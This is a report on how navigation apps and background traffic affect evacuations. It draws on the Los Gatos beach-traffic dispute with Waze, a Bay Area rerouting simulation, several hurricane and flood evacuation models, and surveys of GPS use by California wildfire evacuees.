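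Drivers following a route planned in advance have to turn around if a road on it is closed. If a bridge on the route is damaged but still open, they can get through, but the trip may take much longer. Suppose 1,500 cars an hour head for a bridge that can normally carry 1,900, and damage cuts its capacity to 950. The line grows by 550 cars an hour, so a driver who arrives an hour later waits nearly 35 minutes. Planning a second route doesn't reduce this risk if it crosses the same bridge.

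An app could detect the slowdown from the speeds of the cars in line if the drivers' phones can still send data. But a drop in capacity is harder to notice than a closure, because cars are still moving and people may not report a problem.

Simulations also rest on assumptions about how drivers respond to such damage. Lee and Ma based their evacuees' decisions on an online survey of people in fire-prone communities, which also asked about the use of real-time navigation. TriplePundit describes a similar project in which researchers ask residents of three communities in Idaho and Oregon about their evacuation plans, then use the answers in simulations that the communities can run themselves. Surveys make it possible to model a town that hasn't burned, but Grajdura and Niemeier caution that people may act very differently in a real disaster from how they say they would. People who plan to follow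 an app may have no signal, and those who plan to wait for an official alert may see the fire or smoke first, as many did in Paradise.

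## Ordinary traffic routed onto an evacuation road in Los Gatos

Ordinary traffic can fill an evacuation road before anyone orders an evacuation. In Los Gatos, California, Highway 17 leaves Silicon Valley and climbs over the Santa Cruz Mountains toward the beaches of Santa Cruz. On hot weekends, more cars head for the coast than the highway can carry, and navigation apps show drivers routes through town that avoid the jam. In 2019, a group of residents accused Waze, which Google owns, of blocking the road they would need to escape a wildfire.

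### How beach traffic gets into town

The Los Gatos Complete Streets and Transportation Commission's *Beach Traffic Ad Hoc Committee Final Report* (2025) cites a 2022 estimate by VTA, the regional transportation authority, that 24 percent of Highway 17's traffic cuts through Los Gatos at the weekend peak, compared with 6 percent at the weekday peak. In NBC Bay Area's *Los Gatos Officials Blocking Popular Santa Cruz Avenue Shortcut*, town officials say about 2,000 extra vehicles use the shortcut on a normal Saturday and as many as 7,000 on a holiday.

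Matt Morley, then the town's public works director, described a typical beach day in the staff report *Discuss the Dynamics of the Summer of 2018 Cut Through Traffic* (Morley, 2018). By his account, the highway is slow enough by about 10:30 a.m. for apps to send drivers onto the main streets. Toward noon those streets jam too, and drivers turn into residential ones. At about 2 p.m. the highway starts to recover and the residential streets clear. On July 28, 2018, town staff watched a long line of cars on Hernandez Avenue, a hillside street, disappear almost at once.

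That same weekend, hardly any through traffic used nearby Tait Avenue. All the apps still showed a construction closure on that route, and Morley thought this significantly influenced the traffic. Although this is only one observation on one street, it suggests that many of the drivers were following an app.

The commission's committee names regional demand for trips to Santa Cruz as the main cause of the traffic problem and lists navigation apps among several things that make it worse. Longtime residents told committee members that some beach traffic cut through town before the apps existed, on routes that only locals knew.

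### The accusation against Waze

In a 2019 press release, *Google's Waze App Blocks Wildfire Escape Route for Residents*, the Los Gatos Historical Society claimed that thousands of beachgoers' cars had blocked the "single escape route" from the Glenridge and Almond Grove neighborhoods and the hills beside them. The group called this a death sentence imposed by Google and warned that a fire could kill far more people than the 85 who died in Paradise. Jeffrey Siegel, a technology consultant, had founded the society that year to campaign for the town's older neighborhoods.

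Siegel showed ABC7 News a video of cars crawling through the neighborhood. Alison Ahmed, who lives on a marked wildfire escape route, said drivers cutting through had left her stuck at home. Siegel said in the Business Journal's *Los Gatos resident* (2019) that a five-minute drive to the supermarket could take 45 minutes on a weekend.

The congestion is well documented, including by the town's own staff and committees. The predicted deaths are less well supported, because neither Siegel nor the society published a calculation of how long an evacuation would take with or without beach traffic. They pointed out that USA Today had rated the wildfire hazard in Los Gatos at 4.06 on a five-point scale and in Paradise at 3.81, but a hazard rating doesn't measure how fast people can leave. None of the town documents or news reports describes a wildfire evacuation that beach traffic delayed. The AI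 Incident Database, a public catalog of harms linked to AI systems, includes the case but uses the word "allegedly" in its title.

Morley reported in 2018 that police had maintained their response times to priority calls during heavy traffic. A year later, Captain Bill Murphy of the Santa Clara County Fire Department told ABC7 News that traffic had not affected the department's response so far, but that it could hinder firefighters coming in and residents getting out. Good response times on ordinary weekends offer limited reassurance about an evacuation, because several hundred households can't use the opposite lane to pass a line of cars as a single ambulance can.

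The danger is also confined to a small part of the year. Morley estimated that beach traffic affected residential streets for 20 to 25 hours over a summer, about 1 percent of the hours between Memorial Day and Labor Day. The chance that a summer fire coincides with a jam is higher than 1 percent, because hot weather brings out beachgoers and also dries vegetation.

Siegel spoke to several members of Waze's government affairs team but didn't get the change the society wanted. Waze didn't answer the Business Journal's request for comment. ABC7 News asked Waze and Google for a response, but its report doesn't include one from either company.

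In 2018, Los Gatos had already sent the companies a list of streets to reclassify from "residential collector," a street that gathers traffic from smaller ones, to "residential." Morley credited only Waze, the target of the 2019 campaign, with making adjustments. Apple and Google acknowledged receiving the list, but Google Maps apparently kept sending drivers down the same streets.

The Town of Los Gatos' *Beach Traffic Questions and Answers*, last revised in 2023, gives the town's view of why the requests achieved so little. According to the town, the companies didn't want to modify their algorithms any further because each attracts customers by finding them faster routes. If one stopped showing the shortcuts, a competitor could gain an advantage by keeping them. The companies may see it differently.

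### What the 2019 evacuation assessment found

A month after the press release, the town completed its own review of the roads out of the hills, the *Wildland Urban Interface Evacuation Assessment* (2019). It covers the southern part of town, where houses meet flammable vegetation. This area had about 3,091 homes and 6,800 residents, close to a quarter of the town. More than half of the homes were within a quarter mile of the area's northern edge, on flatter ground with more ways out.

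The assessment contradicts part of the society's claim. The Almond Grove and downtown zone, with 635 homes in the fire-risk area, is mostly a traditional street grid with several exits. At its western end, however, Ridgecrest Avenue is the only way out to the west. Ridgecrest was also one of the streets that beach traffic hit hardest in 2018.

Other neighborhoods come closer to having a single escape route. All roads in the Civic Center zone, which has 537 homes, share one way in and out. The 94 homes in the Kennedy East zone all depend on Kennedy Road. The commission's committee says beach traffic affects Kennedy Road on especially busy days, but doesn't specify which part of the road. The residents' worry may therefore apply more strongly across town from Almond Grove.

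The assessment mentions through traffic in only one sentence, which says that many additional vehicles could be on the routes out of Almond Grove if an evacuation coincided with a busy summer weekend. It gives no road capacities, traffic counts or clearance times, so it can't show how much time those vehicles would add to an evacuation.

### What the town did next

The town council accepted the assessment in October 2019, and most of the work that followed concerned vegetation. The town's timeline, *Wildfire Preparedness in Los Gatos*, lists stricter rules for clearing weeds along roads, about 11 miles of roadside clearing in 2021 and 2022, and a full-time emergency manager position that the council approved in 2025. Clearing roadsides makes fire less likely to close an exit road, but it doesn't reduce the number of cars on it. A progress report, *Ad Hoc Wildfire Committee Report Implementation*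 (2021), set a three-to-five-year timeframe for studying alternate evacuation routes.

The town had already tried to control the traffic itself. In 2016 it closed South Santa Cruz Avenue at Wood Road, near a Highway 17 on-ramp, on summer weekends. The Town of Los Gatos' *Cut-Through Traffic Project* (2017) reports significant relief in the neighborhoods south of Highway 9. But the closure also pushed traffic onto Highway 9 and into the area around Kennedy Road, where some homes have only one way out. During a trial of one-way traffic on North Santa Cruz Avenue, apps similarly sent drivers along side streets and back to the same on-ramps.

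State law bars the town from closing public streets to everyone except residents, and it lets the police chief close a road for safety only in extreme circumstances. In 2018 town staff drafted an amendment that would have let local governments prohibit anyone from directing vehicles onto streets not designed for that traffic. The draft made an exception for public safety officials, who might need those streets in an evacuation.

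The commission's committee now favors installing physical barriers, such as posts that emergency crews can unlock, in several neighborhoods at once. The barriers would keep beach traffic off residential streets whatever the apps recommend. But if the posts also close a street that residents need as a second exit, someone has to unlock them before the evacuation starts.

### How cars already in line lengthen an evacuation

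Suppose 1,000 cars leave a neighborhood at the same time on a road that can let out 1,000 cars an hour at its far end. If the road is otherwise empty, the evacuation takes one hour. If 250 beachgoers' cars are already waiting ahead of them, the road has to let out 1,250 cars, and the last evacuee gets out after an hour and a quarter. At 26 feet per car, the length Zhao and Wong use, the 250 waiting cars form a line about 1.2 miles long.

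More beachgoers may keep arriving. Suppose 400 an hour turn onto the road just before the bottleneck and always find a gap. Evacuees and the cars already in line then have only 600 places an hour between them. If officers stop the new arrivals after half an hour, 200 more cars have gone through, and clearance time is

(1,000 + 250 + 200) / 1,000 = 1.45 hours

If nobody stops them, it is

(1,000 + 250) / (1,000 − 400) = 2.08 hours

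The original line of cars adds 15 minutes. Cars that keep arriving add another 12 minutes if officers stop them after half an hour, or 50 minutes if they don't. Closing the entrance quickly therefore matters more in this example than clearing the cars already there.

An app could raise or lower the number of new arrivals. If it detects the jam and sends later drivers elsewhere, arrivals might fall from 400 an hour to 100, and clearance would take about 1.4 hours even without a closure. If Highway 17 is even slower, the app might keep sending drivers to the evacuation road.

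Spreading out departures reduces the effect on clearance time. If the same 1,000 evacuees leave evenly over three hours, the road has room for them and for the 400 new arrivals an hour, and the original line disappears within the first hour. The last evacuee then meets no delay, but the first to leave still waits about 25 minutes and may be the one closest to the fire.

The hills of Los Gatos are on the south side of town, so people escaping a fire there would mostly drive north. Beachgoers drive south in the morning, so many of the waiting cars would be in the opposite lane from evacuees. They could still block intersections and driveways, and residents have reported traffic so heavy that they couldn't back out. The town expects emergency vehicles to pass beach traffic in the northbound lane, but in an evacuation that lane would be full of residents leaving. If fire closed Highway 17, beachgoers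 might also turn around and join them.

A simulation that adds a fixed number of cars to each road misses much of this. The modeler needs to know where the background traffic is when the evacuation starts, which way it is going, when it stops arriving, and how its drivers respond to the jam. KLD's Berkeley study included through traffic, but the commission's committee reports that Los Gatos has no continuous traffic records and that historical data from companies like Google are unavailable.

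No published simulation of a Los Gatos evacuation appears to include navigation app users. The closest evidence comes from a model of ordinary traffic across the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Rerouting across the Bay Area on an ordinary day

*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-scale Traffic Systems* (Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane, 2023) uses the Mobiliti simulator to model one day of traffic, with 19 million trips on about a million road links. Drivers who can't reroute take the route that would be fastest on empty roads. The others start the same way but can request a better route during the trip.

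Each request goes to a controller, a part of the program that stores current travel times for the whole network. A road sends the controller a new travel time when it has changed by a minute, or by less on very short links. A vehicle can ask about its route when it enters a new link, but no more than once every five minutes. The controller then makes two checks:

- It compares the current travel time for the rest of the trip with the time on empty roads. If the delay is more than two minutes and more than 20 percent of the empty-road time, it searches for a faster route.
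- The vehicle switches only if the new route saves more than two minutes and more than 20 percent of the current travel time.

For example, suppose a driver's remaining trip would take 20 minutes on empty roads but now takes 30. The ten-minute delay is long enough to trigger a search for a new route. The new route must save more than six minutes, so the driver would accept a 23-minute route but refuse a 25-minute one, whereas SUMO's drivers would take either by default.

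Chan and colleagues varied the share of drivers who could reroute from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Total delay was lowest when every driver could reroute, but the gains became smaller above 70 percent. The total distance driven hardly changed. Even at 100 percent, only 2 percent of trips changed route, because most drivers never met serious congestion. Those trips were 16 minutes shorter on average than in the run without rerouting.

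Some of the traffic that left larger roads moved to local ones. When everyone could reroute, about 7,000 kilometers of local roads gained vehicles. Three-quarters of that length received fewer than six extra vehicles during the morning peak. But 440 kilometers were congested, which Chan and colleagues define as carrying more than 75 percent of capacity. Rerouting had created the congestion on 110 of those kilometers. San Jose, the large city next to Los Gatos, was among the most affected.

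The regional average and the complaints from Los Gatos are therefore compatible, because rerouting can save time overall and leave most local streets almost unchanged while jamming a few of them. The newly congested roads make up less than 2 percent of the local roads that gained traffic. The analysis of local roads compares only the two extremes, so it doesn't show how much of the new congestion would appear at lower shares.

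Simulated traffic matched real traffic best when 60 percent of drivers used navigation apps. Chan and colleagues note that this agrees with surveys in which 55 to 65 percent of American smartphone owners used online maps or navigation daily. The share is four times the 15 percent that Zhao and Wong assumed for evacuees in the Berkeley Hills. This difference is a reason to model background drivers separately from evacuees, since people driving to a beach may rely on an app more than residents leaving their own neighborhood.

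These results don't show how traffic would move in an evacuation, because the model simulates an ordinary day with morning and evening rush hours. It includes no fire, closed roads or Saturday beach traffic, and its drivers are going to thousands of different places rather than the same few exits.

In the study, letting drivers check their routes every minute instead of every five minutes had little effect on total delay, because nearly all drivers who rerouted did so only once. On an evacuation road that fills in a few minutes, checking less often could matter much more. The study assumes that drivers always accept the new route, and it doesn't simulate traffic signals in detail, although it reduces the capacity of roads that have them.

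### State law and the new evacuation plan

Three California laws require local governments to look at evacuation routes in the safety element, the part of a city's or county's general plan that deals with hazards:

- Senate Bill 99 (2019) requires them to identify residential developments in hazard areas that don't have at least two emergency evacuation routes.
- Assembly Bill 747 (2019) requires them to assess the capacity, safety and viability of evacuation routes under a range of emergency scenarios.
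- Assembly Bill 1409 (2021) adds the places people would evacuate to.

Counting evacuation routes is easier than assessing their capacity, and it has some value. ABC7 News' *Study highlights wildfire evacuation risks on Bay Area coast* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara found that communities with more than six major evacuation routes had a significantly better chance of avoiding deaths. But two routes full of beach traffic count the same as two empty ones, so capacity under realistic conditions is more relevant for Los Gatos. Other cities have commissioned capacity studies, including Kimley-Horn's *Evacuation Route Capacity Assessment* (2023) for Monterey, which covers wildfire and flood scenarios. None of the three laws requires cities to model navigation apps.

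In July 2025, Los Gatos asked for proposals for a simulation-based evacuation plan and received three. In *Discuss, Consider, and Provide Direction Regarding Wildfire Risk Mitigation Program Options* (Todd, 2025), the town's emergency manager warned that limited road capacity could slow an evacuation when demand was highest. The report proposed using the simulation to choose road improvements, such as parking restrictions, turnouts and wider roads.

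Staff then recommended the consultancy Dudek. According to Todd (2026), in *Authorize the Town Manager to Execute a Professional Services Agreement with Dudek*, the contract is worth up to $346,930, of which the neighboring city of Monte Sereno pays about $56,000. The council approved it unanimously on April 7, 2026, in a single vote on 13 routine items, according to the Town of Los Gatos' *Minutes of the Town Council Meeting* (2026). The project was due to start on May 1.

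The scope of work attached to Todd's report addresses the main gap in the 2019 assessment. Dudek will count traffic at up to five entrances to the area on weekdays, typical weekends and beach weekends, and use the counts to check a model of ordinary travel. It will then simulate evacuations with each of these three kinds of background traffic in Vissim, a program that models each car individually. Separate software will model up to three fires. The plan also covers contraflow, phased evacuation and up to two emergency timing plans for each traffic signal.

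Dudek prefers "reasonable and probable" scenarios to worst cases, which it thinks often overwhelm local roads and lead to inaction. A fire during a beach traffic jam is improbable judged by the number of hours involved, so this preference could have excluded it. The scope includes beach traffic but doesn't commit Dudek to combining it with every fire.

The scope also doesn't mention navigation apps. Traffic counts from a beach weekend will include the cars that apps have already sent into town, so the simulation can start with a realistic number of vehicles, but the counts can't show where the apps would send those drivers once fire or police closed a road. To test the residents' claim about Waze, Dudek would need to simulate the same fire without beach traffic, with beachgoers who keep to their routes, and with beachgoers who reroute.

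Dudek does not appear to have published results yet. The town plans to revise its emergency operations plan in 2027 and align it with the new evacuation plan.

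## Hurricane simulations with traveler information

A hurricane evacuation can put hundreds of thousands of vehicles on a few highways over several days. *Evacuee Route Choice Decisions in a Dynamic Hurricane Evacuation Context* (Robinson and Khattak, 2012) reports that before Hurricane Floyd in 1999, the trip out of Charleston, South Carolina, took more than nine hours on average, and many people leaving Florida spent over 24 hours on the road. Some stretches of interstate run parallel to a rural highway that drivers can use to get around a jam. On such a long trip, many drivers may also have to refuel at the same time.

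Most evacuees have a particular place in mind. *Testing the Hurricane Evacuation Modeling Package (HEMP)* (Bian, 2025) cites a survey from the New Orleans area after Hurricane Ida in 2021, in which half of evacuating households stayed with friends or relatives and 41 percent in hotels. An app can change these evacuees' route but usually not their destination, whereas the simulated drivers in Paradise could use any exit. Departures before Ida were also spread over four days, with 20 percent of evacuees leaving three days before landfall, 27 percent two days before, 40 percent the day before and 13 percent on the day itself.

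### Diverting around a blocked lane in Virginia

Robinson and Khattak simulated an evacuation of Hampton Roads, a coastal region of Virginia with about 1.7 million residents, almost 1,500 bridges and five tunnels. Their program moves about 750,000 vehicles in packets of ten. Hampton Roads has never had a mass evacuation, so they took departure rates from recommendations for the region and chose the fastest, at which half the evacuees leave within 5.6 hours. Even if each of the region's six main evacuation routes could carry 4,276 vehicles an hour, as Interstate 64 can, moving 750,000 vehicles would take 29 hours.

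Drivers in the model normally stay on the designated routes, because the program adds a penalty to the travel time on other roads. The researchers estimated how many would leave these routes from a survey of more than 800 potential evacuees, which they had described in Robinson and Khattak (2010), *Route change decision making by hurricane evacuees facing congestion*. Thirty-four percent said they would leave the route as soon as they met congestion, even without traffic information. The others' answers depended on the length of the delay and on information from the radio, message signs or the state police. In the model, every driver heading toward the congestion can receive traffic information, rather than a fixed share of them. The survey answers determine how many act on it in each six-minute period.

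The test closed one of two outbound lanes for an hour, which cut the road's capacity to 35 percent. Robinson and Khattak did this on Interstate 64 and on US-460, a state highway, with these results:

| Road | Information | Vehicles on the alternate route | Vehicles past the site in 3.3 hours | Duration of the queue (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-64 | None | 741 | 12,067 | 166 |
| I-64 | Provided | 4,444 | 12,734 | 87 |
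| US-460 | None | 529 | 9,430 | 195 |
| US-460 | Provided | 1,255 | 9,404 | 190 |

Traveler information cut the duration of the queue on I-64 by almost half but made no significant difference on US-460. The I-64 reduction is based on a duration of 166 minutes without information. The paper's text gives 196 minutes, which would make the reduction larger.

The alternate routes explain the contrast. In one hour, the closure on I-64 held back about 2,800 vehicles that the road could otherwise have carried. The parallel highway, US-60, can carry 3,570 an hour, and drivers could reach it from four exits. On US-460, the closure held back about 2,300 vehicles, but the side road around it can carry only 312 an hour. If just the 34 percent of drivers who needed no information had turned off, they would have exceeded that road's capacity nearly fourfold. Cars also backed up where the side road rejoined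 the highway, less than a quarter of a mile past the closure. Robinson and Khattak warn that such jams could block roads that emergency crews need, and suggest that officials could use traffic information to discourage drivers from diverting there.

The timing of detours also mattered. Without information, drivers on I-64 began to turn off after about half an hour at the exit nearest the closure, and the queue soon blocked access to it. With information, many left the interstate about 16 miles before the closure, while they could still reach a ramp.

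Even on I-64, information reduced the queue much more than it shortened the evacuation as a whole. Robinson and Khattak estimated that the extra traffic past the site was equivalent to six minutes of evacuation time. Farther back, the interstate narrows from three lanes to two, and advice about the road ahead cannot increase the number of cars that get through that point.

They don't report how information changed the clearance time for the region. In an earlier simulation by Robinson, crashes and breakdowns, about 1,400 per evacuation by default, lengthened the total evacuation by less than 10 percent. Other drivers could change routes, and those who had been held up later found the road ahead clear. Better routing around incidents could therefore save at most about that much, although an app might also direct drivers to spare capacity on roads that the official plan doesn't use.

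### Accurate information and compliance in a Dutch flood model

Robinson and Khattak modeled drivers as either having information or not, while Pel and colleagues varied how accurate the information was and how closely drivers followed official instructions. Pel and colleagues tested this on a hypothetical flood with two starting points, 5,000 vehicles at each, and roads that carry 2,000 vehicles an hour. The water reaches the southern starting point after an hour and a half, then moves north at two kilometers an hour.

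The model sets departures by the formula

departures = γ × instructed departures + (1 − γ) × preferred departures

where γ is the share of people who leave when told to. For routes, it adds a penalty to any road that differs from the instructions, so a driver disobeys only if the time saved is worth more than the penalty. With no penalty everyone takes the route that looks fastest, and with an infinite one everyone obeys.

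All 10,000 vehicles escaped when everyone followed their assigned departure times and routes. Fewer escaped as compliance fell. At first, this was only because people left at the times they preferred and overloaded the roads. At low compliance, drivers who ignored their assigned routes further reduced the number that escaped. Route instructions therefore mattered most when people had already disregarded the departure schedule.

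Fewer vehicles escaped when drivers had perfect information than when the information was slightly inaccurate. With perfect information, every driver took the direct road. The lines formed before the first junction, so drivers who reached it had finished waiting and saw a clear, short road ahead. Taking the longer road would have let the people behind them leave sooner but made their own trips longer. Small errors in the information sent some drivers the longer way, which increased the total flow.

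This is the same externality as in the two-exit town, but more damaging. A road that takes 2,000 vehicles an hour can admit at most 3,000 of the 5,000 vehicles at the southern starting point before the flood arrives. Pel and colleagues say that the size of the effect is specific to this small network, but that they found the same pattern in larger cases. Forecasts of travel times helped everyone in some cases and made the result worse in others.

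In a separate application to Rotterdam, a city of more than 600,000 people, Pel and colleagues simulated about 500 road links and varied exits, information, instructions, compliance and road conditions. Clearance times ranged from 24 to 48 hours. Pel and colleagues don't break down this range by cause, so we can't tell from it how much of the 24-hour difference is due to information.

### Reconstructing the Hurricane Irma evacuation

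In September 2017, officials ordered about 6.5 million Floridians to leave before Hurricane Irma, and heavy traffic filled the main highways for five days. *Reconstructing and analyzing the traffic flow during evacuation in Hurricane Irma (2017)* (Feng and Lin, 2021) uses the state's three-hour traffic counts from parts of these highways to estimate the traffic on a network of more than 10,000 road links.

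Feng and Lin estimated trips from traffic counts, whereas an equilibrium model usually calculates the traffic on each road from a list of trips. They divided Florida into 15 zones and, for each pair of neighboring zones, estimated the number of trips that would produce the traffic counted on the main highway between them. They assumed a user equilibrium, so when the highway is slow, the model puts enough cars on the side roads to make them equally slow. It then removes excess trips where traffic from different zones shares a road, and adds long-distance trips that bypass the zones in between.

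The estimate depends on how quickly delays grow as a road fills. For three-lane interstates, Feng and Lin fitted

t(f) = t₀ × (1 + 0.9 × (f/c)^9.5)

to Florida traffic data. A trip that takes an hour on an empty interstate then takes 1.9 hours when the road is at capacity, and 3.2 hours when traffic is 10 percent higher. Cabannes's version of the formula gives only 1.15 and 1.22 hours. On roads like these, moving a small share of cars elsewhere could save everyone else a lot of time, if the other roads have room.

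Feng and Lin estimate that about 4 million vehicles evacuated. More than half of the traffic leaving both Tampa and Miami headed first for the Orlando region, and peak traffic from the two cities arrived there at almost the same time on September 7. This caused a severe jam on Interstates 75 and 95, which led to more jams in southern Florida. About two-thirds of the vehicles leaving Orlando had come from Tampa and Miami.

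Smartphone location data support the estimated evacuation rates. In Tampa, for example, the model estimates that 53 percent of people left, compared with 56 percent in the phone data. The rate for Miami is less certain because the paper gives both 39 percent and about 46 percent. Travel times also agree fairly well. One driver reported on Twitter that the trip from Miami to Gainesville took 14 hours, and the model estimates 12 to 14.

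The model's estimates of traffic on side roads have no such direct check. Feng and Lin estimate that the total flow out of Miami was four to seven times the flow counted on the main highway, so most of the estimated flow comes from the equilibrium assumption. If many drivers stayed on a jammed interstate out of habit, the side roads carried less traffic than the model shows. That is quite possible, since *Estimating Road Network Accessibility during a Hurricane Evacuation* (2020), another study of Irma, cites a survey in which GPS had little effect on evacuees' final routes.

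Navigation apps could have helped many people around Orlando on September 7 if the side roads had room for more cars, but live data could have saved drivers little time if those roads really were as slow as the interstates. The reconstruction can't show which was true, because it assumes that drivers had already found the fastest routes.

### Changing the evacuation orders for Irma

For a later model, described in Feng and Lin, *Modeling and Analyzing the Traffic Flow during Evacuation in Hurricane Irma (2017)*, the same researchers dropped the equilibrium assumption. Drivers now choose a road at each intersection, based on current congestion. Feng and Lin assume that everyone can see it through GPS or a tool such as Google Maps, which makes this the closest of the hurricane models discussed here to a simulation of app use. The share of drivers who choose road k is

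e^(−θ × T_k) / the sum of e^(−θ × T_j) over all roads j leaving the intersection

where T_k is the time on the next stretch of road k plus the shortest remaining time after it. A larger θ makes drivers more likely to choose the fastest way.

The value that best fitted the traffic counts was 0.021 per minute, which means that drivers respond weakly to differences in travel time. If one of two roads is ten minutes faster, only 55 percent of drivers take it, rising to 78 percent if it is an hour faster. A simple routing app would recommend the faster road to all its users, so these drivers behave as if many couldn't see the traffic data or ignored it. The fitted value may also compensate for errors elsewhere in the model, such as in the assumed destinations.

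Feng and Lin used the model to test different dates for the evacuation orders:

- When Miami's order came a day earlier, the two peaks no longer met. Peak traffic at the busiest point on I-75 fell by 10 percent, from 3,064 to 2,770 vehicles an hour.
- When Tampa's order came a day earlier, the peak rose by 10 percent.
- When Tampa's order came a day later, the peak didn't change.

The first reduction, of 294 vehicles an hour, is well above the model's typical error of 85 at that point. But the earlier Miami order also lengthened the whole evacuation by half a day, measured until 95 percent of vehicles had reached their destinations or left Florida. The evacuation would still have ended half a day before the predicted landfall. As with phased evacuation in the Berkeley Hills, spreading out departures lowered the peak but did not shorten the evacuation.

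Officials would also have had to issue the earlier order based on a less certain forecast. Between September 5 and 7, the predicted track shifted between Florida's two coasts, and some people who had fled west from the Atlantic coast ended up in the storm's path.

None of these tests identifies a measure that would have cleared Florida sooner. The state didn't use contraflow during Irma because of logistical concerns, and Feng and Lin don't simulate it. Florida opened road shoulders to traffic on four corridors. The model includes the open shoulders, but Feng and Lin didn't run it with the shoulders closed, so their results don't show how much time this measure saved.

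### The share of informed drivers before Hurricane Ida

Bian's report on Hurricane Ida in Louisiana simulates the last 72 hours before landfall, with evacuees leaving four parishes around New Orleans for 14 destinations. It comes closest to the Berkeley Hills experiment because it directly sets the share of drivers with current traffic information, at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. Bian compares the simulated traffic with counts from four highway detectors, and the model with 50 percent informed drivers fits best. The report doesn't give a clearance time for each share.

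The evidence for a 50 percent share of informed drivers is weak. On I-10 westbound, the typical hourly error in the best group of runs was about 880 vehicles with 30 percent informed drivers, 680 with 50 percent and 840 with 70 percent. The average flow there was 1,645 vehicles an hour, so the error was large even in the best run. The sharp dip at 50 percent could be chance, because the error would probably change more smoothly if the share of informed drivers were the cause. On US-90, the error was nearly the same for every share when drivers simply minimized travel time.

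None of these studies simulates a commercial navigation app or reports how clearance time changes with the share of people using one. Together they suggest that the effect depends heavily on spare capacity, but they don't show whether an evacuation with 60 percent app users would end sooner than one with 20 percent. Repeating the Ida runs and recording when the last vehicle arrived would test this directly.

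### When a secondary road helps

Robinson and Khattak conclude from the Virginia tests that diversion works when drivers hear of a blockage early and can turn onto an alternate route at several points well before the blockage. The alternate route must also have enough capacity. A parallel highway such as US-60 meets both route conditions, but many rural roads don't.

A traffic signal in a small town can halve a road's capacity, as the one at the Chico end of Skyway did in the Paradise simulation. At half capacity, a highway with one outbound lane would carry about 950 vehicles an hour, less than a quarter of what I-64 can carry. Bian cites a simulation in which flashing signals yellow on main evacuation routes and red on minor cross streets reduced delays significantly compared with normal signal timing. If an app sent drivers onto one of those cross streets, they would face the flashing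 red signal and have to wait for a gap in traffic.

Connected and automated vehicles could ease this bottleneck. Bian describes a proposal by Chang and Edara in which these vehicles reserve their passage through intersections during a hurricane evacuation. This system cut total delay by 80 percent compared with the next best signal control, but communication delays and errors remain a practical problem.

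Officials may also restrict the ramps that lead back to the interstate. The Hampton Roads plan closes some ramps to I-64 and meters many others to balance traffic across routes, according to the Virginia Transportation Research Council's *An Operational Analysis of the Hampton Roads Hurricane Evacuation Traffic Control Plan* (2006). In Robinson and Khattak's simulation, many diverted drivers return to I-64 after passing the blockage, but they would have to stay on the slower road if their ramp were closed.

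Fuel is harder to assess because none of these models tracks how much each car has left. Feng and Lin cite a report that nearly 40 percent of Miami's gas stations had run out as Irma approached. A driver who takes a detour to save an hour could run out of fuel before reaching a working pump, and on a road with one outbound lane, the stopped car can block everyone behind it. Robinson and Khattak's earlier work considered messages listing the services available along an alternate route, which would help drivers judge this risk.

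The risk of driving into floodwater depends on when people leave. Someone who leaves two days before landfall can probably use a low-lying road safely, but the 13 percent who left on the day of Ida's landfall had a much smaller safety margin. The Federal Highway Administration advises planners to designate only evacuation routes that they don't expect to flood from rain or storm surge during the evacuation, preferably with wide shoulders and few trees nearby. Traffic on US-90, which runs closer to the coast than the other highways in Bian's study, was lighter in the last 15 hours of the simulation period, perhaps because drivers considered it too risky. An app that chose routes only by speed could recommend such a road because other drivers were avoiding it.

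## What surveys and location data show about evacuees' routes

Modelers can simulate an evacuation with any share of drivers receiving live traffic data. To find a realistic share, researchers have to survey evacuees or examine records of their movements. Surveys after three sets of California wildfires found that the share was low.

### How many evacuees follow GPS directions

Wong, Broader and Shaheen (2020), in *Review of California Wildfire Evacuations from 2017 to 2019*, surveyed people affected by the October 2017 fires north of San Francisco, the December 2017 fires in Southern California and the 2018 Carr Fire, which reached the city of Redding. Between 78 and 87 percent of all respondents, including those who stayed home, had navigation in their car or on their phone. Far fewer evacuees followed it:

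| Fires | Evacuees surveyed | Followed the GPS route | Used GPS but rarely followed it | Did not use GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California, 2017 | 37 | 18.9% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Southern California, 2017 | 175 | 18.3% | 4.6% | 77.1% |
| Carr Fire, 2018 | 254 | 7.5% | 5.5% | 87.0% |

About 7 of the 37 evacuees surveyed in Northern California followed GPS, as did about 32 in the Southern California survey and 19 in the Carr Fire survey. Even if each survey were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 10 to 34 percent in Northern California, 13 to 25 percent in Southern California and 5 to 11 percent for the Carr Fire. Across all three surveys, 58 of 466 evacuees followed GPS, or 12 percent, slightly below the 15 percent that Zhao and Wong used as their baseline.

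Another 23 evacuees used GPS but rarely followed it. They were more than a quarter of the 81 who used GPS, but most of the simulations assume that drivers with live data always take the recommended route.

The samples weren't random, because transportation agencies, community groups and news outlets posted the surveys online and people chose whether to answer. They responded between three and nine months after the fires began. About 70 to 77 percent of respondents were women, depending on the survey, and Zhao and Wong note that participants tended to be wealthier and to own more vehicles. Online recruitment probably attracted people who are comfortable with apps, which would make the measured share too high. But nearly all respondents lived in the affected counties, and visitors are more likely to need directions, so the share could be too low for a resort town.

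Following GPS also differs from rerouting. A driver who turned on directions but took their usual road counts as a GPS user, though the app changed nothing. Someone who looked at a traffic map on their phone and then picked their own way may have answered no, even though live data changed their route. The surveys also count evacuees, while the simulations count vehicles, and one phone can guide two vehicles if a household's second car follows its first.

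### Short trips and familiar roads

Wong and colleagues suggest that wildfire evacuees need GPS less because they travel short distances and know the roads. About two-thirds of evacuees in each survey stayed within their home county, and most reached their destination in under two hours. Citing earlier work, Wong and colleagues say that hurricane evacuees make substantial use of GPS.

However, trip length can't explain the difference between the wildfires. Evacuees were more than twice as likely to follow GPS in Southern California as in the Carr Fire, but 66 percent stayed in their county in both cases.

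The evidence on hurricanes is also mixed, because the Irma survey found that GPS had little effect on final routes. Both findings could be right, since a driver going from Miami to Atlanta may keep the directions on for the whole trip and still take the interstate they would have taken without them.

Drivers who know the roads don't necessarily know which ones are jammed. Between 22 and 26 percent of respondents recalled being extremely worried about traffic before they decided whether to leave, a larger share than followed GPS. Some of them might have benefited from live traffic data that they had but didn't use.

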